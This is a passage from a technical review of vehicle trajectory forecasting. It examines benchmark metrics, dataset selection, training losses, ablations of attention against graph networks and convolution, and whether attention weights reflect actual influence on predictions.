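Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalizes a model for giving the true path little probability and for predicting a slightly wrong position with too much confidence. Its value depends on the unit of length and on how many time steps the likelihood covers, so NLL values from different papers are rarely comparable.

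Mean average precision (mAP) uses confidences only to rank the predicted paths. Waymo's evaluation pools the paths predicted for all targets and sorts them by confidence. A path is a hit if it is the most confident path for its target whose endpoint lies in the rectangle described above. At each point in the list, precision is the share of paths so far that were hits, and recall is the share of all targets hit so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Waymo calculates it separately for eight shapes of recorded path, from standing still to U-turns, and averages the results, so U-turns count as much as straight driving. Plain mAP counts a second path in the same rectangle as a false alarm, while soft mAP ignores it. Seff and colleagues explain that soft mAP is the main score for separate forecasts and mAP is the main score for joint ones.

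The overlap rate is the share of joint predictions that contain a collision at any time step. It uses only the most confident mode and includes collisions with the other predicted paths and with the recorded motion of other road users.

### One case worked through

Suppose a model predicts three paths with final errors of 1, 4 and 8 metres and gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The second column of numbers below shows the effect of swapping the first two probabilities. For NLL, assume each path's endpoint has a Gaussian one metre wide in both directions.

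| Score | Probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | Probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| minFDE | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error of the most likely path | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| brier-minFDE | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| Miss at 2 metres | No | No |
| NLL of the endpoint | 4.6 | 2.8 |

In the first column, brier-minFDE is 1 + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.81. A planner that relied on the most likely path would be off by 4 metres, but both forecasts have the same minFDE and both count as successes under the miss rate. The Brier penalty separates them by 0.65 metres.

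Under Waymo's rules, the outcome also depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the target is fast, the horizon is eight seconds, and the second path ends 4 metres too far along the correct lane. It still ends in the rectangle, so with the original probabilities it is the hit. If the first path also ends in the rectangle, mAP counts it as a false alarm, although it is the closest of the three. If the second path instead ends 4 metres to the side, it is a false alarm and the first path is the hit.

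### What best-of-K scoring hides

Adding a predicted path can lower minADE and minFDE but never raise them. Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of paths in a simple LSTM model and found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more. For the same model, mAP peaked at three paths for the three- and five-second horizons and at six paths for the eight-second horizon.

A model with six guesses can therefore use the last two for swerves onto the pavement or into oncoming traffic without worsening its minFDE. However, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that many unlikely paths, without a reliable ranking, can cause an automated car's planner to brake abruptly in a normal situation.

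Accuracy measures can also miss collisions. Scoring each car's forecast separately does not penalise forecasts that run two cars through each other, and the overlap rate checks only one of the six joint modes. In the contest, even that check is coarse, because Waymo accepts positions at half-second intervals. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres in that time and needs only about 0.4 seconds to clear the path of a car crossing in front of it, so a collision can fall between two samples.

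The recording also shows only one of the futures that could have followed. At a fork where 90% of drivers go left, two models might both predict the left and right paths perfectly, but one assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 each. Both models have a minFDE of zero whichever way the driver goes. Over many drivers, the average Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, and the average NLL also favours the first. When a driver goes right, though, these probability-based scores favour the second model, whose probabilities are less accurate.

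Many similar scenes are needed to tell which predicted probabilities are correct. Zhan and colleagues note that data from cars fitted with sensors rarely contain several recordings of the same situation at the same place. Drone footage of one roundabout contains hundreds, but a model trained and tested on that footage is again tested on the road it was trained on.

Woven Planet's *Prediction Competition* called scoring multi-path forecasts "a highly complex task" and advised entrants to use measures besides the official one. None of the scores above measures how well a vehicle drives when its planner uses the forecast.

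### Why scores do not carry over between datasets

The datasets differ so much that the same constant-velocity model had a final error of 7.89 metres on the first Argoverse dataset and 17.44 metres on Argoverse 2. The prediction horizon doubled from three to six seconds in Argoverse 2, and Wilson and colleagues chose harder scenes.

The mix of road users also affects average error. In the Waymo data, the same method has an average error of 11.0 metres for vehicles and 1.55 metres for pedestrians, who cover less ground in eight seconds. Adding pedestrians to a benchmark would therefore lower its average error without any improvement in prediction. Wilson and colleagues warn against concluding from the smaller errors that pedestrians are the easier problem, since a small error about a pedestrian can be more dangerous than a larger one about a car.

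Other differences between evaluations are easy to miss in a results table. Some allow five predicted paths and others six. They also use different error limits for counting a miss, and a minADE computed jointly for all road users in a scene is stricter than one computed separately for each. Even on the same recordings, two teams may select different targets or treat short tracks differently, as happened with the pedestrian results for Social LSTM. Models can be compared reliably only if they were tested on the same scenes under the same rules.

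### Ordinary driving and selected interactions

Most recorded driving is uneventful, and Ettinger and colleagues describe driving straight at constant speed as the common case in raw data. In highD, for example, 110,000 vehicles make only about 5,600 complete lane changes, so a model that never predicted a lane change would seldom be wrong.

An average over such data hides the difficult cases. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres for the 90% of targets that drive straight and 3 metres for the 10% that turn. The average error is then 0.75 metres. Cutting the error on turns by 1 metre lowers the average to 0.65 metres, and so does cutting the error on straight paths by 11 centimetres. Published results have similar proportions of straight and turning targets. MoCAR's overall error is so close to its error on gentler paths that only about a tenth of the targets can have turned sharply.

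Dataset builders look for eventful scenes. Wilson and colleagues scored every track in their recordings on the type of road user, its motion, the complexity of the map, the surrounding traffic and its relation to the recording car. The highest-scoring track in each scene became the main target. This track also had to be visible for all 11 seconds of the scene, which excludes road users that disappear behind a lorry, as often happens in real driving.

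Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger archive with database queries, such as one for two road users whose paths cross within a given time. They looked for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close encounters and hard acceleration, and labelled the two road users involved. In the resulting interactive validation set, 77.5% of pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% a vehicle and a cyclist. The standard test set is also selective, favouring targets that do not drive straight or at constant velocity.

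To check the selection, they gave a model the recorded future of one road user and measured how much its forecast for another changed. The change exceeded a fixed threshold for 73% of pairs in the interactive set and 48% in the standard set. The interactive set contains more dependence between road users, but the standard set contains it too. A changed forecast doesn't prove that one road user influenced the other. If two cars are waiting at the same red light, knowing that one will move off in three seconds reveals that the light will change, so the other will probably move too.

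Zhan and colleagues instead use timing to identify interactions. For two vehicles whose paths meet, they divide each vehicle's distance to the meeting point by its speed, and count the pair as interacting if the two times come within three seconds of each other. For example, two cars travelling at 10 m/s, one 20 metres from the point and the other 30 metres from it, are one second apart and qualify. At a stop sign, a wait of more than three seconds counts as an interaction. By these rules the dataset has 13,375 interacting pairs. It also includes near-collisions and one slight collision.

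All of these rules infer interaction from the tracks rather than from human judgements of which neighbours affected the target. Other researchers have since collected such judgements.

### Training to the score

The loss, the quantity that training minimises, often resembles the benchmark score. In winner-takes-all training, only the path closest to the recording learns from it:

$$k^*=\arg\min_k\lVert\hat y^k-y\rVert,\qquad L=-\log p_{k^*}-\log\mathcal N\left(y\mid\hat y^{k^*},\Sigma^{k^*}\right)$$

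The first term raises the winning path's probability and the second moves that path towards the recorded one. As with minFDE, the loss does not penalise the other paths for where they go. According to Wu, Luo and colleagues, training on the full NLL instead often makes all the paths collapse into nearly the same one.

Winner-takes-all training closely resembles K-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters. In both, each data point belongs entirely to the nearest centre, and the best place for a centre is the average of its points. K-means spreads its centres over the data, so it tends to cut one large cluster into several pieces.

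Splitting one manoeuvre across many paths distorts their ranking by probability. Suppose a driver goes straight with probability 0.8, turns right with 0.12 and turns left with 0.08. If 16 paths at different speeds share the straight option equally, each gets 0.05. A single path for the right turn gets 0.12 and ranks first, although going straight is almost seven times as likely.

Many models produce 64 paths and then keep a handful, so a poor ranking affects the final forecast. Wu, Luo and colleagues compared several ways to get from 64 paths to five. These are the final errors in metres on nuScenes (EMP is a small, fast predictor):

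| Model | Five most probable | Most probable, skipping near-duplicates | Merged into five clusters | Trained to output five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 8.29 | 7.02 | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| MTR, end-to-end version | 5.37 | 4.44 | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| EMP | 4.86 | 4.40 | 2.53 | 2.45 |

Merging groups nearby endpoints and averages the paths in each group, weighted by probability. It cuts the error by about half or more without retraining, so the 64 paths included good forecasts that could not be picked out by their probabilities. On the Waymo data, merging reduced Wayformer's final error from 10.99 to 4.97 metres but raised the miss rate from 0.70 to 0.76. This can happen because an average of several endpoints may be fairly near all of them but not close enough to any.

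Their second remedy corrects the probabilities and leaves the paths alone. Each recorded future is shared among the paths in proportion to

$$w_k=\frac{p_k\,\mathcal N(y\mid\hat y^k,\Sigma^k)}{\sum_z p_z\,\mathcal N(y\mid\hat y^z,\Sigma^z)}$$

and a small added network learns to predict these shares. A central path that is close to many recorded futures then gains probability even if it rarely wins. For Wayformer's five most probable paths, this cut the final error by 31% on nuScenes but by only 6% on the Waymo data, where the miss rate again rose. When the number of paths is fixed in advance, the team recommends training the model to output exactly that number.

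### One distribution, several scores

Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, argue that accuracy measures reward conflicting strategies. To lower minFDE, a model should place several paths close together where the target will most probably end up, since one of them may then finish very near the true position. For mAP and the miss rate, one path per rectangle is enough, and the rest should cover other possibilities. MTR's two versions fit this pattern, since the one with the lower distance error also had the lower mAP. *Mode-as-Sequence* uses the benchmark's definition of a hit in its training rule.

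Knoche and colleagues instead train for NLL and choose the paths afterwards. Their model, DONUT-NLL, outputs a probability distribution over future positions. They sample many possible endpoints from it, then pick the six paths that would score best if the distribution were correct. For minFDE, they shift six endpoints to minimize the expected distance from the true endpoint to the nearest of the six. For mAP, they repeatedly pick the endpoint that would be a hit for the most samples not yet covered.

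On Waymo's test set, the same trained network gives very different results depending on this last step. IMPACT, the comparison here, had the best soft mAP of the earlier models as an ensemble and the lowest minFDE as a single end-to-end model:

| Forecast | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT-NLL, paths chosen for mAP | 0.502 | 0.090 | 1.33 |
| DONUT-NLL, paths chosen for minFDE | 0.165 | 0.120 | 1.03 |
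| IMPACT, several models combined | 0.480 | 0.109 | 1.13 |
| IMPACT, single end-to-end model | 0.443 | 0.127 | 1.05 |

DONUT-NLL has the best value in every column, but only by using two different sets of paths. Choosing paths to score well on distance cuts its soft mAP by two thirds, even though the network is the same. A gap of a few hundredths between two models on a leaderboard may therefore reflect how they select paths rather than how well they predict.

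The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between training methods. On the validation scenes, when each network simply output its own six paths, winner-takes-all training gave a minFDE of 1.05 metres and the best NLL variant gave 1.22. When the paths were chosen for minFDE, winner-takes-all gave 1.08 and the NLL variant 1.02. Winner-takes-all got slightly worse because its probabilities did not match what drivers did, so choosing the best paths under its distribution did not reduce the actual error. QCNet's minFDE worsened much more in the same test. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to QCNet describing uncertainty along axes fixed by the target's last recorded heading, which no longer fit once the target has turned.

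The published results cover only the Waymo data, and in early trials on Argoverse 2 the best NLL variant tended to overfit. That variant lets its mode probabilities change over time, which weakens the link between early and late positions on a path. The study's scores depend only on endpoints, so they would not reveal inconsistencies earlier in the path. The selection step handles one road user at a time and has not yet been extended to joint forecasts.

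## How much accuracy attention has added

Two models on a leaderboard usually differ in their decoders, training losses and methods of choosing the final paths, so the gap between their scores does not measure what attention contributes. Papers often credit attention anyway. For example, *Query Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhou, 2023), which introduced QCNet, says that transformers with factorised attention have raised accuracy "to an unprecedented level".

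Unlike a simple predictor, such a transformer receives the neighbours' motion, uses attention to weight the neighbours where an older model would use pooling or a graph network, and may also weight past moments. To separate these effects, researchers remove or replace one part, retrain the model and compare the errors. In the best-controlled of these experiments, information about neighbours reduces the error by 3% to 17%, depending on the error measure and how the model combines the information. Attention does little better there than a graph network of the same size. The evidence on temporal attention is mixed.

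### Why the model has to be retrained

Deleting the neighbours from a trained model's input is quicker than retraining without them, but the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a final error of 1.00 metre, which rises to 1.60 metres when the neighbours are deleted. If the same design trained from the start without neighbours reaches 1.05 metres, the neighbours' tracks reduce the error by 5 centimetres. The other 55 centimetres arise because the first model learned to depend on an input that it no longer gets. The softmax redistributes the deleted tokens' weight among the remaining ones, and the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

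A model retrained without neighbouring vehicles can also learn substitutes for that information. If the target is already braking, for example, its own track may indicate a slower car ahead. Deleting neighbours from a trained model's input can also understate their value, since the error may stay the same only because that model never learned to use them. Deletion is a reasonable test of what one trained model relies on, but not of how useful the information is.

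Retraining a network without one of its parts is also an imperfect test of that part, because two runs of the same design give slightly different errors and removing a part usually makes the network smaller. A careful ablation therefore repeats each run and replaces the removed part with one of similar size, but few papers do both.

### What neighbours are worth

*LaneRCNN* (2021) comes close to a controlled comparison of attention with alternatives. It uses the first Argoverse dataset and predicts three seconds of motion from two seconds of history. The model's encoder gives each road user its own small graph of nearby lane pieces and stores that road user's motion on them. The experiment keeps the encoder and decoder fixed and changes only how information passes between road users. One version uses transformer-style attention between all of them. Another uses a graph network, in which a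 small network computes a message for each pair of road users and each road user pools the messages it receives. LaneRCNN's own method copies all road users' information onto one shared map of the lanes, passes it along the lanes by convolution, and copies it back.

| How road users exchange information | Final error, one path (m) | Final error, best of six (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.45 | 1.29 | 10.8% |
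| Attention between all road users | 3.10 | 1.24 | 9.8% |
| Graph network between all road users | 3.15 | 1.25 | 9.9% |
| Shared lane graph, plain averaging | 3.11 | 1.25 | 9.9% |
| Shared lane graph, LaneRCNN's pooling | 2.85 | 1.19 | 8.2% |

Attention to neighbours lowers the error of the single most likely path by 10%, but the error of the best of six paths by only 4%. Without information about a queue ahead, a model can still predict that the target brakes in one path and drives on in another, so one of the six will be close either way. A single path can cover only one of these outcomes. Best-of-six scores therefore understate how much attention to neighbours helps a planner that needs a prediction of which future is likely. Some of the gain may also come from the extra layers, which the version without attention to neighbours lacks.

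The encoder matters as much as attention to neighbours. In separate runs without any exchange between road users, *LaneRCNN* compared storing the target's motion lane by lane with the usual single vector. The final version of the lane-by-lane encoder lowered the best-of-six error from 1.46 to 1.29 metres, more than three times the gain from attention to neighbours. When the model predicted a single path, the two gains were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35 metres.

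On the first Argoverse dataset, assuming constant velocity gives a final error of 7.89 metres, copying the future of the most similar recorded track gives 7.88, and an LSTM with a map gives 6.45. LaneRCNN's error on the test scenes is 3.69 metres when it predicts one path. Of the roughly 4-metre improvement over the simplest methods, attention between road users would account for about 0.35 metres and the lane graph for about 0.60. Most of the rest must come from the target's own motion and the map. The motorway results for STA-LSTM had the same pattern, with a much larger gain from learning the target's own motion than from adding neighbours.

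Displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions, may be the wrong measure of attention's effect. In *Convolutions for Spatial Interaction Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a lower displacement error does not necessarily mean a model handles interactions better. They also counted how often a predicted path overlaps another vehicle or an obstacle. MotionLM's ablation supports this finding, since repeated attention between road users reduced predicted collisions far more than average error.

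### Attention against graph networks and convolution

In the table above, attention beats the graph network by 1% to 2% with the same number of layers and channels, about as much as one copy of MotionLM typically differed from another. The way LaneRCNN turned each road user into a token made a bigger difference. With attention, averaging over all of a road user's lane pieces gave an error of 3.10 metres, while pooling along its past track gave 3.22. *LaneRCNN* suggests that methods which connect every road user to every other may have reached the limit of their accuracy.

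The shared lane graph does better than both, with a one-path error 8% lower than attention's and a miss rate 16% lower. Attention in this experiment works on one vector per road user, which keeps little information about how lanes connect. On the lane graph, two cars affect each other through the stretch of road they share. Plain averaging onto the graph loses the whole advantage, however. The successful version also accounts for where each piece of information lies relative to the lane segment that receives it. Later transformers such as QCNet build relative positions into attention, so this result does not show that a lane graph would beat them.

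Su and colleagues tested convolution against a graph network in a model that detects vehicles in lidar scans and forecasts them four seconds ahead. For each vehicle, it cuts a square out of a feature map of the surroundings, turned to match the vehicle's heading. A few convolutional layers reduce the square to one vector. The team found that:

- convolution handled interactions as well as the graph network or better, and ran faster
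- adding convolution to a model with a graph network helped considerably
- adding a graph network to a model with convolution helped only a little.

Their graph network takes the largest value among the messages instead of a softmax-weighted average, so the comparison is not a direct test of attention. Still, the comparison and the near tie in *LaneRCNN* together suggest that a well-designed convolution can do most of what attention between road users does. The square it covers must be large, reach well ahead of the vehicle and rotate with it. Deo and Trivedi's grid was nearly as accurate as STA-LSTM on motorways, where all the traffic runs the same way and the grid doesn't need to rotate.

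*基于Transformer与图注意力网络的车辆轨迹预测模型* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies that report much larger gains from attention. It combines a transformer with graph attention, which computes a weight for each connected road user. On NGSIM, the model's error is 27% lower than that of a transformer with convolution at three seconds and 49% lower at five. These differences are hard to reconcile with the other results and may have more to do with the convolutional baseline than with attention.

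The other large gain comes from Han and colleagues, whose attention block cut GRIP++'s error at three seconds by 58%. GRIP++, which uses graph convolution, seems to have been easy to beat on these recordings. Its error for vehicles is already 1.74 metres after half a second, and 1.97 metres with the attention block. Assuming constant velocity would give an error of only half a metre over that time for a car braking at 4 m/s². A third model, S2TNet, has an average error of 1.17 in the same comparison, against 1.38 for GRIP++ with the attention block and 2.51 without it. Much of the 58% may therefore come from correcting faults that a better baseline would not have had.

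Accuracy can depend on the pattern of attention as well as on whether a model uses attention at all. Scene Transformer's average error was 5% lower with factorised attention than with full attention, a larger difference than *LaneRCNN* found between attention and a graph network.

### Attention over past moments

In STA-LSTM, temporal attention lowered the one-second error by about 0.5%, but that model's LSTM had already summarised the history. 陈 and colleagues offer a test over a longer horizon. Their baseline, LSTM-GAT, also has graph attention over neighbours, so the main difference is that a transformer takes over from the LSTM:

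| Horizon | Reduction in error from using a transformer |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 13.0% |
| 2 s | 10.2% |
| 3 s | 14.3% |
| 4 s | 18.2% |
| 5 s | 21.6% |

The accuracy gain roughly doubles as the prediction horizon increases from two to five seconds. Older motion plausibly matters more for predictions further ahead, but a transformer also has feedforward layers and residual connections besides attention, and any of these could contribute to the gain.

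MTR won Waymo's contest with an encoder that pools each track into one token, which is strong evidence that a model can do without temporal attention. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) does the same in its scene encoder, and keeps the separate time steps of the target's own track only for the step that picks candidate paths. The Waymo data have just one second of history, so temporal attention has little to select from.

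How a model uses the past has a clearer effect on Argoverse 2, which provides five seconds of past motion. RealMotion divides each recording into consecutive scenes and carries its tokens from one scene to the next, where the current tokens attend to the older ones. *PanguMotion* (Ren, Li and Song, 2026) reports that RealMotion's one-path final error is 4.10 metres with this method and 4.51 when the model treats every scene separately. The best-of-six error is 1.30 metres, compared with 1.42. RealMotion also carries over its earlier predicted paths. The PanguMotion model doesn't, but using consecutive scenes still reduces its two errors by 9% and 6%. Dividing up the recordings also changes the training data, so attention to the older tokens may not explain all of the improvement.

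### More attention layers

PanguMotion adds an attention block from Pangu-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Training keeps the block's weights fixed and adjusts only the layers that connect it to the rest of the network. PanguMotion's one-path final error is 4.05 metres, 1.3% lower than RealMotion's, but its best-of-six error is 0.8% higher.

That small gain depends on the choice of language-model block. Ren and colleagues also tried Pangu's first, ninth and seventeenth blocks, its last three or last six together, and a block from another language model, LLaMA. All six versions had one-path errors of 4.11 to 4.27 metres, higher than RealMotion's. They chose the best version using the same scenes on which they report the gain, which tends to overstate it. They suggest that Pangu's training on Chinese text may have helped it represent space, but the experiment doesn't test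 this. Raskoti and Li similarly found that adding a transformer layer to STA-LSTM raised its error by half.

### Merging and weaving traffic

If attention helps mainly with interaction, its benefit should be largest where vehicles have to make room for one another. Ren (2026), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction using a kinematic feature enhanced-Transformer model*, covers such places in CitySim, a set of vehicle tracks filmed by drone. The model, KF-Transformer, receives five seconds of history and forecasts five seconds ahead. It makes two changes to a standard transformer. The first adds a learned bias to each attention score, which in the usual form depends on how far apart two positions in the sequence are:

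$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+b_{i-j}$$

The second puts convolutions into the feedforward network. Some of them skip positions, so a small filter covers a longer stretch of the sequence.

| Type of road | RMSE (m) |
|---|---|
| Plain motorway section | 1.93 |
| Motorway merge or exit | 2.07 |
| Weaving section of an urban expressway | 2.33 |

KF-Transformer did better than a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a graph network and a standard transformer, but it combines new attention scores with convolution, so its lead does not measure the effect of attention alone. The error is 7% higher at merges and exits than on a plain motorway section, and 21% higher in weaving sections, where vehicles joining the road cross the paths of vehicles leaving it. Interaction alone cannot explain these differences, because vehicles in weaving sections also change lanes more often, and a lane change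 is harder to forecast than steady driving even on an empty road.

### What else improved

Many other parts of the models changed over the same years, and some of those changes affected accuracy at least as much. For example, when Xu and colleagues trained MoCAR's network for forecasting alone, its best-of-six final error on Argoverse 2 was 1.27 metres. Their full training method reduced the error by 8%, to 1.17 metres, without changing the attention or any other part of the architecture. This method first teaches part of the network to compress short pieces of recorded path into codes and reconstruct them, then adds a penalty for predicted codes that differ from those of the true path. Without it, MoCAR was slightly less accurate than QCNet, which had an error of 1.25 metres on the same scenes.

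Switching to a larger set of anchored queries raised MTR's mAP by about a fifth. *Recall to Predict* takes this further by retrieving whole paths from a bank of physically possible ones and adjusting them in the decoder. For Scene Transformer, rotating the training scenes and leaving some road users out of them lowered the error for vehicles by 9%.

Combining several trained models also raises scores. Eight copies of MotionLM together had a joint mAP 27% higher than a single copy. TENET, a transformer that used K-means to merge the outputs of an ensemble, won first place in an Argoverse 2 challenge with a brier-minFDE of 1.90. QCNet reached 1.91 as a single model, so a ranking that mixes single models with ensembles can hide real progress.

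Model size does not explain the latest gains on Argoverse 2. MoCAR is more accurate than QCNet and about as accurate as DONUT, but it has 6.3 million parameters, compared with 7.7 million for QCNet and 9.0 million for DONUT.

Accuracy depends heavily on how closely the training data match the test data. Xu and colleagues took models trained on Argoverse 2 and tested them on the first Argoverse dataset without retraining. MoCAR had a best-of-six final error of 1.24 metres, QCNet 1.55, DONUT 1.58 and DeMo 2.03, although DeMo and MoCAR are equal on Argoverse 2. Even MoCAR was slightly less accurate than LaneRCNN, a 2021 model with no attention between road users, which was trained on the first dataset and reached 1.19 metres on its validation scenes.

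### The leading models of 2026

Xu and colleagues compare single models on the Argoverse 2 test scenes. The choice of models is theirs, and it leaves out ensembles:

| Model | Main way of combining information | Final error, one path (m) | Final error, best of six (m) | Miss rate | brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDGT | Graph transformer | 5.37 | 1.60 | 0.21 | 2.24 |
| MTR | Attention to the nearest tokens | 4.39 | 1.44 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
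| HeteroGCN | Graph convolution | 4.40 | 1.34 | 0.18 | 1.90 |
| QCNet | Attention over time, map and neighbours in turn | 4.30 | 1.29 | 0.16 | 1.91 |
| DeMo | Separate queries for direction and motion | 3.74 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 1.84 |
| DONUT | Attention with relative positions, repeated as the path grows | 4.06 | 1.16 | 0.14 | 1.79 |
| MoCAR | QCNet's order of attention, repeated as the path grows | 4.08 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 1.83 |

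DONUT leads on brier-minFDE, the benchmark's ranking score, while DeMo predicts the best single path. Among the models Knoche and colleagues compared on the Waymo data, DONUT-NLL has the highest soft mAP, 0.502.

Attention is so common among these models that its presence is a weak indicator of accuracy. HDGT and DONUT both use it, but DONUT's best-of-six error is 28% lower than HDGT's. HeteroGCN, meanwhile, matches QCNet on brier-minFDE.

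The best-of-six error has fallen by 10% since QCNet, although newer models use much the same kinds of attention. The newer step-by-step models differ in when they apply it. QCNet's encoder attends to the target's surroundings at the moment of prediction. DONUT and MoCAR attend again from each new position along the predicted path, so their predictions for a turning car can use information about the road it is turning into. On sharp turns, their final errors are 2.01 and 1.99 metres, about 15% below QCNet's. On other paths, both models are only 3% better than QCNet. The two models represent motion differently but gain almost the same amount on sharp turns, which suggests that the repeated attention is responsible. Confirming this would require retraining one of them with its attention limited to the surroundings at the starting point.

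## Attention weights and actual influence on the prediction

Attention can improve a forecast without its weights showing which road users the forecast depends on. A weight is an intermediate number, and later steps determine how much it affects the predicted path. When researchers remove neighbours and measure the effect, the results match the weights only loosely. Some neighbours even make the forecast worse, which a weight between 0 and 1 cannot show. Researchers still often treat the weights as evidence of influence. Lin and colleagues took STA-LSTM's weight maps as a sign of which vehicles drivers respond to, and Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, treat a neighbour's weight as a measure of its importance.

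### What happens after the softmax

Because attention adds up weighted value vectors, the size of a neighbour's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight:

$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector multiplied by the learned matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. Suppose a parked car gets a weight of 0.6 and has a vector of length 0.1, while the car ahead gets a weight of 0.2 and has a vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.06 and 0.4, so the car ahead contributes nearly seven times as much with a third of the weight.

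Trained networks do produce such mismatches between weight and influence. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2020) examines BERT, a language model whose input includes a marker after each passage of text. These markers get very large weights but have short vectors, so they contribute little. The larger the weight on a marker, the shorter its vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), whereas for ordinary words the two were almost unrelated (−0.06). The markers seem to receive weight that isn't needed elsewhere, much as an empty token can in a traffic model.

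The residual connection makes the weights an even poorer guide to influence, because it carries the target's own state past the attention step. A later study, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), estimated how much of a token's new state comes from other tokens. For BERT, the estimate was 97% based on the weights alone, 85% with vector lengths included, 22% with the residual connection added, and 19% with the rescaling step that follows also included. The share was higher in models with fewer layers, at 37% in a very small version of BERT, so it may also be higher in driving models. Even so, a weight of 0.67 on the car ahead does not mean that two thirds of the target's new state comes from that car.

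Attention weights become harder to interpret with each further layer. If car B's token has already collected information from car C, some of the weight that the target gives B in the next layer falls on information from C. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer language model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this change in the first layer, but only −0.11 to 0.29 in the other five.

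Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back through the layers. It halves every weight, adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers' weight matrices together. Suppose that in the second layer the target gives B a weight of 0.7 and itself 0.3. In the first layer, B gives C 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the target attends only to itself. A map of the second layer's weights shows zero for C. Under rollout, 0.35 of the target's state comes from B's token, and 0.4 of B's token comes from C, so C gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, B gets 0.21 and the target keeps 0.65.

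In the verb model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. In a larger pretrained model that classifies texts as positive or negative, it raised the correlation with another measure of importance only from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which overstates attention's share if the 19% measured in BERT is typical. It ignores differences in vector length and the feedforward networks between attention steps.

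Finally, a single map has to combine several heads. If one head gives a car a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, even if later layers make almost no use of the second head. Attention can also differ between layers. In *Importance is in your attention*, Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) examined LaneGCN, a driving model with two layers of attention between road users. In the median scene, at least one neighbour's share of the attention changed by 0.37 from one layer to the other.

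### A dispute about language models

The best-known argument over attention as explanation concerns text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mostly tested bidirectional LSTMs on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

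In Jain and Wallace's tests on film reviews, attention weights correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance. The rank correlation was 0.37 with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting the word. These two measures generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006.

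Attention weights correlated better with gradients in a simpler model that processes each word separately before weighting it, reaching about 0.65 on film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens the correlation because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text, even though an attention map shows each weight over a single word. They also acknowledge that gradients and the effect of deleting a word are not definitive measures of importance, and that many unimportant words can lower a rank correlation.

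Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. In their view, a second set of weights that gives the same answer shows that more than one explanation is possible, but does not make the original one false. Jain and Wallace had also chosen the alternatives separately for each text, independently of the network that normally computes the weights, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them.

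Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as freely as before. They then tested whether the new weights helped a simple network that processes each word without its context. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.50 with the alternatives. On a similar task about anaemia, it did equally well with both sets.

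Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original model with equal weights on all words. On two sets of news texts, its score fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both sets from their later tests, because attention weights cannot explain much when the model does almost as well without them. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, meaning ones that make sense to people, but warn against treating it as the one faithful account of what the model did.

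The objection that different attention weights can produce the same prediction is probably weaker for trajectory prediction. A film-review classifier reduces about 180 words to one number, so many weightings can give the same result. A trajectory model may have only eight neighbours to weight and outputs dozens of coordinates, so fewer weightings can give the same prediction.

The problem of mixed hidden states only partly affects STA-LSTM. Each of its spatial weights refers to a single vehicle, just as each weight in the simpler text model refers to a single word, but its temporal weights have the same problem as the weights in the text LSTMs. In a transformer with several layers of attention between road users, the spatial weights have this problem too.

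### Tests in driving models

Hazard and colleagues tested the link directly in a driving model. They trained LaneGCN on the nuPlan dataset, took 2,000 scenes and removed neighbours from each. The target was the automated vehicle itself, with an eight-second horizon. They then compared each removed neighbour's attention score with the change in the predicted path and the change in its error:

| Neighbour removed | Correlation with change in path | Correlation with change in error |
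|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Second highest | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Third highest | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| All of them | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The attention score gives some indication of how far the predicted path will move when the most-attended neighbour is removed, but a much weaker indication of whether the prediction will become more or less accurate. The link between score and path movement weakens further down the ranking, probably in part because the scores of lower-ranked neighbours are all small and vary little.

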